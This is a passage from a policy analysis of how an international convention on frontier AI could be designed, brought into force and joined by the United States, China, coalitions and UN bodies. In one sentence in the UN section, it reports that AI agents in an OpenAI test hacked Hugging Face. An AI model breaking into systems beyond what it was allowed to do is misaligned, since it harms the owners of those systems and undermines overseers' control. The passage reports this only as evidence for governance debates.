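Naming no states creates a different problem, because any twenty countries could then bring an AI convention into force, even if none of them develops frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol avoided this by requiring eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI convention could set a similar threshold for the share of the world's computing capacity. But a country with more than a third of the world's AI chips could then block the convention alone, and one with more than two-thirds could bring it into force with a few small allies and without its main rival.

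Starting different duties at different times would be better. Reporting, audits and the creation of national bodies could begin after any ten ratifications, while limits on training would begin only once both the United States and China had ratified. If each country had an 80 percent chance of ratifying, the limits would have a 64 percent chance of starting in time, but the other duties could start without them. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone is a precedent. It set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them for itself, and it took effect in 1969 among the states that did.

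### Changing the technical rules

An ordinary amendment usually binds only the states that accept it, so it can take years and leave members under different rules. Numbers that will soon be out of date, such as compute thresholds, therefore belong in an annex that is easier to amend.

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote, and the change normally binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each state must ratify. An AI convention could similarly let the parties lower a training threshold by a vote but require ratification for a new kind of duty, such as a limit on the computing used to run finished models. Parliaments may be reluctant to approve a treaty whose numbers other countries can change. The convention could reassure them by capping how far a vote may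 move a threshold, perhaps at a factor of ten.

Even an easier procedure can be slow. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list. A change to the list can pass without a meeting if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The members did not add these agents until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

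Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a six-month delay in revising a threshold weakens it by a factor of about 1.7, which drafters can allow for by setting the threshold somewhat lower. A 27-month delay would weaken it by a factor of about 12.

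Fixed review dates help only if they come often enough. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed document. If the compute used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold between conferences. The annual review in Miotti's draft would suit AI better. If the parties could not agree, the compute threshold could fall automatically in line with the agency's latest estimate of how much algorithms had improved.

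### Reservations and withdrawal

The Montreal Protocol forbids all reservations. Drafters of an AI convention also have to avoid optional wording that has the same effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main principles and duties to them, whereas Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". Private companies build most frontier models, so in a treaty on those models, a choice like Ukraine's could exempt most of what the treaty is meant to cover.

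Few powerful states would join a treaty they could never leave. A party to the test ban treaty may withdraw with six months' notice if it explains which "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized its supreme interests", according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). In practice each state judges its own supreme interests, so the notice period gives more protection than the required explanation.

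For AI, the notice period for withdrawal should be longer, perhaps a year, and inspections should continue throughout. A state with many chips could finish a large training run within weeks of leaving, so other governments need to prepare their response before that state's duties end. Chips that a state acquired through its membership should still be monitored after it leaves. Otherwise, a government could join to build up its computing capacity and then withdraw.

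### Speed against depth

Past treaties took anything from a month to several years to enter into force after they opened for signature.

| Treaty | Ratifications or other consent required | Time to entry into force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification, 1986 | Any 3 states | 1 month | Report accidents that could affect other countries |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 named states | 2 months | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water |
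| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | 15 months | Cut the use of listed chemicals |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 named states and 40 others | 20 months | No spread of nuclear weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | 51 months | Destroy the weapons and accept inspections |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force | No nuclear explosions |

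The treaties in the table that entered into force fastest required few states to consent and omitted the most intrusive inspections. If the compute used for frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would grow more than sevenfold in the 15 months that the Montreal Protocol took to enter into force, and more than 900-fold in the 51 months that the Chemical Weapons Convention took, not counting negotiations. A convention with detailed inspections could be obsolete before it entered into force, while one that states could bring into force within months might only require them to report accidents.

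Provisional application can reduce this conflict. The law of treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the text provides for it or the negotiating states agree. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade on this basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

An agency can do a lot before its treaty enters into force, as the test ban shows. The ban's signatories already pay for a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The CTBTO (2026) credits the treaty and its verification system with helping to create a powerful norm against testing. The Korea Times reports fewer than a dozen tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The end of the Cold War also contributed to the decline, and late last year the United States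 and Russia both threatened to resume testing. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Its notice period for withdrawal doesn't apply yet either, so Russia could revoke its ratification without waiting six months.

Governments have reason to be careful about which parts of a treaty they apply before ratifying it. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators held that Russia was bound anyway and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. An AI convention should therefore list which articles apply from signature. Incident reporting, a register of large chip clusters and the recruitment of the agency's first auditors could begin then, because most governments could manage them without new laws. Licences and limits on training, which need new laws, would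 have to wait for ratification.

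## Getting states to join

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a convention that entered into force without either country would not address most of the danger, however many other states ratified it. As of December 2026, neither government has agreed to let an international agency check its developers. Supporters of a convention disagree about whether to recruit those two states first, begin with a coalition of willing governments, or invite every UN member from the start.

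### What the American government objects to

On 22 September President Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme" (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He compared people who fear AI with people who warned about global warming, and argued that the first to master the technology wins. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

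The position predates that speech. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

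These statements contain two objections. The first concerns sovereignty, since the administration does not want foreigners deciding what American companies may build. A convention that certifies states would partly meet this objection, because American officials would write and enforce the American rules, though the agency would still audit those officials. The second objection is that restraint would give China the lead, which only a convention that also restrained China could answer.

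Trump supports some government oversight of AI companies. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he said the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. In a social media post he called the existential threat a "hoax" but wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. Trump also supports some international verification. In 2025 he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system.

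AI companies also made a commitment at the White House in September. Other states cannot enforce a company's promise to its own government, so the commitment cannot replace a treaty, though it could supply some of the content for an American law.

### What China supports

China's published position is more favorable to an international body. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 stated that AI should always remain under human control, and supported discussions at the UN on "an international institution to govern AI". It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply chain. Those clauses target American limits on chip exports. If China signed a convention, it would probably ask for relief from those limits, and many American politicians would see that as a reason to refuse.

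China has since founded its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be independent, intergovernmental and headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

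Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no power to set binding standards, inspect a developer or issue a certificate, so on safety the organisation seems able only to host talks and encourage cooperation. Members could give it more work later, as states did with the IAEA, which is why Huang's design for an AI agency builds on the organisation. But certificates from a body founded by China and based in Shanghai would have little credibility in Washington unless outside auditors could check them.

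The organisation's members could also form a rival market. The six founding members named above together have more than two billion people. If Western states refused uncertified models, Chinese developers could still sell to a large part of the world.

### Beginning with the two leaders

An agreement between just the United States and China would cover most frontier training and avoid long negotiations over the text with dozens of governments that have no frontier developers. Scher and colleagues chose this route. It fits the wording of Trump's objection better than the others, since a deal between two governments is hard to describe as globalist. When Trump spoke in September, he was due to meet President Xi Jinping within days, and Roytburg reported that they were expected to discuss AI.

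The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised that managing the risks of advanced models requires international cooperation. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement required much of the two governments or included a way to check compliance. The agreements are evidence that the governments can share a principle, but only weak evidence that they would accept inspectors.

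A limit on training would be much harder to agree on. If it froze capabilities at today's level, it would make the American lead permanent, which might attract Washington and would certainly trouble Beijing. If it let China catch up first, Beijing would find it more attractive and Washington less. Other states would also have reason to worry about a bargain made without them, because two governments that both want to protect their own companies could set lenient limits for themselves and strict ones for everyone else.

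In July, Sam Altman proposed a different version, a forum led by the United States. American leadership might make it easier for an administration that dislikes UN bodies to take part, and allies could join quickly. China is unlikely to accept safety rules from a forum that its main rival leads, so the forum would have to become a joint undertaking before it could limit training in both countries. A forum is also easier to leave than a treaty. It would be most useful for helping states whose companies already work closely together agree on tests and incident reports.

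### Beginning with a coalition

The most prominent attempt to start without the two leaders began with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. Carney has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

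*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Støre and Stubb published on 21 September, asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

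The institution's first two tasks have precedents in ICAO and the IAEA. The third is newer and might be the easiest to begin, because holding a meeting requires no inspectors. But someone has to establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and if the institution has no access to unreleased models, it will find out only when the developer chooses to announce it. National law would therefore need to require developers to report crossings, but the developers most likely to cross the thresholds are in countries that have not signed.

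The President of the Republic of Finland lists leaders from twenty countries as signatories at the launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, also signed. By 25 September Norway's updated list had 26 countries, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). France had given its support two days earlier. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit every EU member, and Italy and Poland were absent, as were Britain, the United States and China. Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

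Kazakhstan signed both the Call and the agreement in Shanghai, so at least one government has been able to join both a Western-led initiative and a Chinese-led one. Drafters looking for governments that could carry proposals between the two groups might start with Kazakhstan.

The Call is not binding, and it leaves unclear who would make testing "mandatory", since it makes its request to companies and only a government can compel them. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed that week's calls for coordination but said they needed practical solutions. He wants every country to require AI companies to get a license before they develop or release systems, to halt the most dangerous work, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Each government could pass such laws without waiting for the others, which is an advantage over a treaty. But most signatories have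 no frontier developer to license, so in practice their laws would apply to foreign companies' sales.

Some of the same leaders went a little further in November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), as did ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also accepted strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation by third parties.

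This declaration is closer to a certification scheme than the September text, and three of the most important American companies accepted it even though their government did not. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company. The declaration remains open to new signatures. It is still only a promise, and a company that withdrew would lose little besides goodwill. The signatory governments could strengthen it by writing the same duties into their laws or procurement contracts.

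The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what a coalition can achieve without every major power. Canada led the negotiations outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, 122 states signed in December of that year, and the treaty was in force by March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty helped make the weapon disreputable, and American governments restricted their use of mines for years. As the threat from Russia grew, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which have signed the Call on AI, left the treaty around the turn of this year so that they could again use mines in their defence. Members of a coalition may likewise abandon limits on AI if a hostile state outside the convention seems to gain from ignoring them.

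Before either leader joins, a coalition can still hire auditors, agree on tests and find out which parts of the scheme fail. It should leave room for both leaders to join later by reserving council seats for states with frontier developers and avoiding any rule that only its own members could satisfy.

### Beginning at the UN

Of the three routes, only the UN can give every state that AI will affect a place in the negotiations. This matters most to poorer countries, which have often been invited to join agreements that others had written. The General Assembly can also open negotiations by a majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could veto their start.

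The first pieces already exist. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity. They summarise the research each year without prescribing policy, and military AI is outside their remit. They have no right to test a model or demand a company's data. Governments and others use the dialogue to discuss the findings and exchange experience, but cannot adopt binding rules there.

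The panel can still affect what governments believe. According to Aguirre, it warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face. A warning from scientists appointed by the whole Assembly is harder to dismiss as Western propaganda than one from an American company. The panel's warnings would be more convincing if it could examine developers' unpublished evidence, so governments might begin by giving it access to incident reports.

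Secretary-General António Guterres wants to go beyond advice. In September he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and asked the leading AI states to share information on emerging dangers. He pointed out that Cold War rivals had recognised the need to manage a risk to their common existence. The comparison is fair, but those rivals negotiated their main nuclear limits with each other and often brought the UN an almost finished text.

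More recently, in 2017, 122 states voted at the UN to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its supporters hope it will slowly change opinion. Supporters of limits on AI may not have decades to wait, and a convention with 150 members but none of the countries developing frontier AI could make governments feel they had dealt with the problem when they had done little about it.

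### Britain and the G20

Britain is trying a smaller forum that includes both leaders, the G20 group of major economies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

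The third of these is the closest to certification, and governments already know how to start on it. The first depends on science that doesn't exist yet, as the AI Security Institute's directors had told Burnham the day before. Under a realistic compact, the first principle would be a reason to limit what unreliable models may do, and no government could declare it already satisfied.

The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The G20 decides by consensus and its declarations do not bind members, so the United States or China could weaken any sentence in one. But if both accepted even the two principles on reporting and independent checks, they would take on duties that the September coalition cannot impose on them. Britain also continues to work with that coalition's founders.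 In November it agreed with Norway to cooperate on AI security, international governance and other subjects (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Initiative | United States and China | What it can do now |
|---|---|---|
| September Call | Neither has signed | Ask companies and governments to act |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China is a founder; the United States is not | Host cooperation among members |
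| UN panel and dialogue | Open to both; the United States voted against the panel's membership | Assess evidence and hold discussions |
| Paris Call | Neither government has signed; some American companies have | Develop common evaluations with willing companies |
| Manchester Compact | Both belong to the G20 | Nothing until members agree on it |

These efforts compete for ministers' time, but they can help one another. A coalition should build the first version of the agency while the two leaders talk directly, with the UN panel supplying evidence to both. The coalition should not wait for a bilateral deal that may never come. It should also leave the draft treaties' limits on training out of its first text, because those limits would restrain hardly anyone if neither leader has joined.

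### Why a leader might accept limits

A simple game shows what has to change before the two leading states would hold back. Suppose each state can either restrain its developers or race. If both restrain their developers, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now add a 10 percent chance that any race ends in a catastrophe worth −10 to both states. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6.

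| A state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain, no risk of catastrophe | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no risk of catastrophe | 4 | 1 |
| Restrain, 10 percent risk | 3 | −1 |
| Race, 10 percent risk | 2.6 | −0.1 |

With no risk of catastrophe, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no amount of inspection changes that unless it comes with a penalty. With a 10 percent risk, each state prefers to restrain if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. If t is the probability that the rival is restraining, a state should restrain when

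3t − (1 − t) > 2.6t − 0.1(1 − t), which gives t > 0.69.

Each government would need to be about 70 percent sure that the other would hold back. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, being 31 percent sure would be enough. The more seriously a government takes the danger, the less sure it needs to be of its rival, and the more willing it will be to accept imperfect inspections. A government that thinks the danger is small will demand near certainty. Below a risk of about 7 percent in this example, even perfect trust is not enough, because a government would do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint.

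The numbers are invented, and the game assumes that a race between two states is no more dangerous than one state racing alone, and that each government has a single opinion. But it explains why Trump's use of the word "hoax" matters more to a treaty than his complaint about globalism. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to give up a lead, whatever form the agreement takes.

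People in the industry are challenging that belief. In July employees of several leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" development (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported the request. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, called the fears overblown. Amodei, Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue then told the Security Council that the world needed common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

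Leading companies would benefit from rules that burden new competitors, as sceptics can point out. But a company also has an honest reason to prefer a treaty to slowing down alone, because slowing down alone loses it customers to rivals. An international limit would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies whose governments enforced it.

Leaders might also accept limits for less alarming reasons. Both governments fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI from the other country, and both would like prompt warning of an accident there. A first agreement on incident reports and stolen model weights would benefit both even if they disagreed completely about superintelligence. It would also create working contacts between the two national bodies, which would build trust before anyone had to discuss a limit on training.

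### What other states would gain

A limit on frontier training would have little direct effect on a country such as Kenya, which signed the Call, because no Kenyan company is likely to reach the limit soon. Kenya could benefit considerably from joining, because its regulators would hear about faults in models that Kenyan banks and hospitals already use, and could rely on tests that they don't have the staff to run. The Call's signatories promise access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region, and say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in who benefits from AI.

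If the agency makes frontier models safer, people in countries outside the convention are safer too, so a government may prefer to let others pay for the agency and enforce its rules. Members therefore need benefits that outsiders do not automatically get, such as detailed test results, training for regulators and a vote on standards. These benefits also have to arrive early, because a promise to share the gains from AI later would remind many governments of unkept promises in other treaties.

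Some middle-sized powers want more than protection. In September, President Macron proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an advanced open-source model, so that none has to become a vassal of a great power. He also said that they must build their own capacity to audit models. Building audit capacity fits easily into a convention, but developing a shared open model may conflict with it, because a national body might have to refuse the release of such a model if it were near the frontier. If the coalition exempted its own model, it would no longer be able to persuade Washington or Beijing to join.

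The fairest offer is to apply the same threshold to every state and assist those whose developers later approach it. A rule naming the countries allowed to own frontier models would be simpler to enforce, but excluded states would have good reason to resist it.

### Reaching American and Chinese companies without their governments

If the United States and China do not join, members can still set conditions for selling in their markets. A foreign developer would need a certificate from a member's national body, even if its own government issued none. Companies in other industries already accept such conditions, and the EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them.

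The size of the market determines how much members can ask for. Suppose members account for a share s of a company's sales, and demand that it hold back a more capable model everywhere as the price of staying in their markets. Every seller in those markets has to meet the same rule, so the company keeps its sales there if it complies. Elsewhere it loses a fraction f of its sales to rivals that ignore the rule. Considering sales alone, it should comply if

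s > f × (1 − s), or f < s/(1 − s).

A company that makes 30 percent of its sales in member states will comply as long as it expects complying to cost it less than 43 percent of its business elsewhere. If member states account for 15 percent of its sales, that limit falls to 18 percent. Testing before release costs far less than either, so even a small coalition could probably get companies to do it. But a company that believed the next model would win it most of the market would leave the coalition's markets rather than accept a worldwide halt to training.

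Members would also lose something if a leading American company left. Their hospitals, banks and armed forces might have to do without its models, and voters might blame the government before the company. The threat therefore works best when several certified suppliers remain.

Washington could also retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada scrapped the tax two days later. Canada is now one of the most active members of the AI coalition. If it excluded an American model, it would face the same pressure and would need the EU and others to act with it.

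Members have some influence over hardware too. The Netherlands, the home of ASML, has signed both the September and Paris texts. Withholding ASML's machines from American suppliers would provoke a crisis among allies and is hard to imagine outside an emergency. Members can more easily regulate data centres in their own territory. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, is the site of a large one. A foreign company that trains a model in a member state has to obey that state's law, whatever its home government thinks of the convention.

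These measures work better on American companies than on Chinese ones. American developers sell subscriptions and online access around the world, and a regulator can order them to stop selling in its country. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a member state could forbid a local bank to use an uncertified model but could not stop people from downloading it.

By setting conditions on market access, members can get outside evaluators into some American companies and make incident reports routine before the United States joins the convention. But those conditions don't give members the right to enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, or any leverage over a government that trains a model for its own use. Both require the consent of the state where the chips are located.
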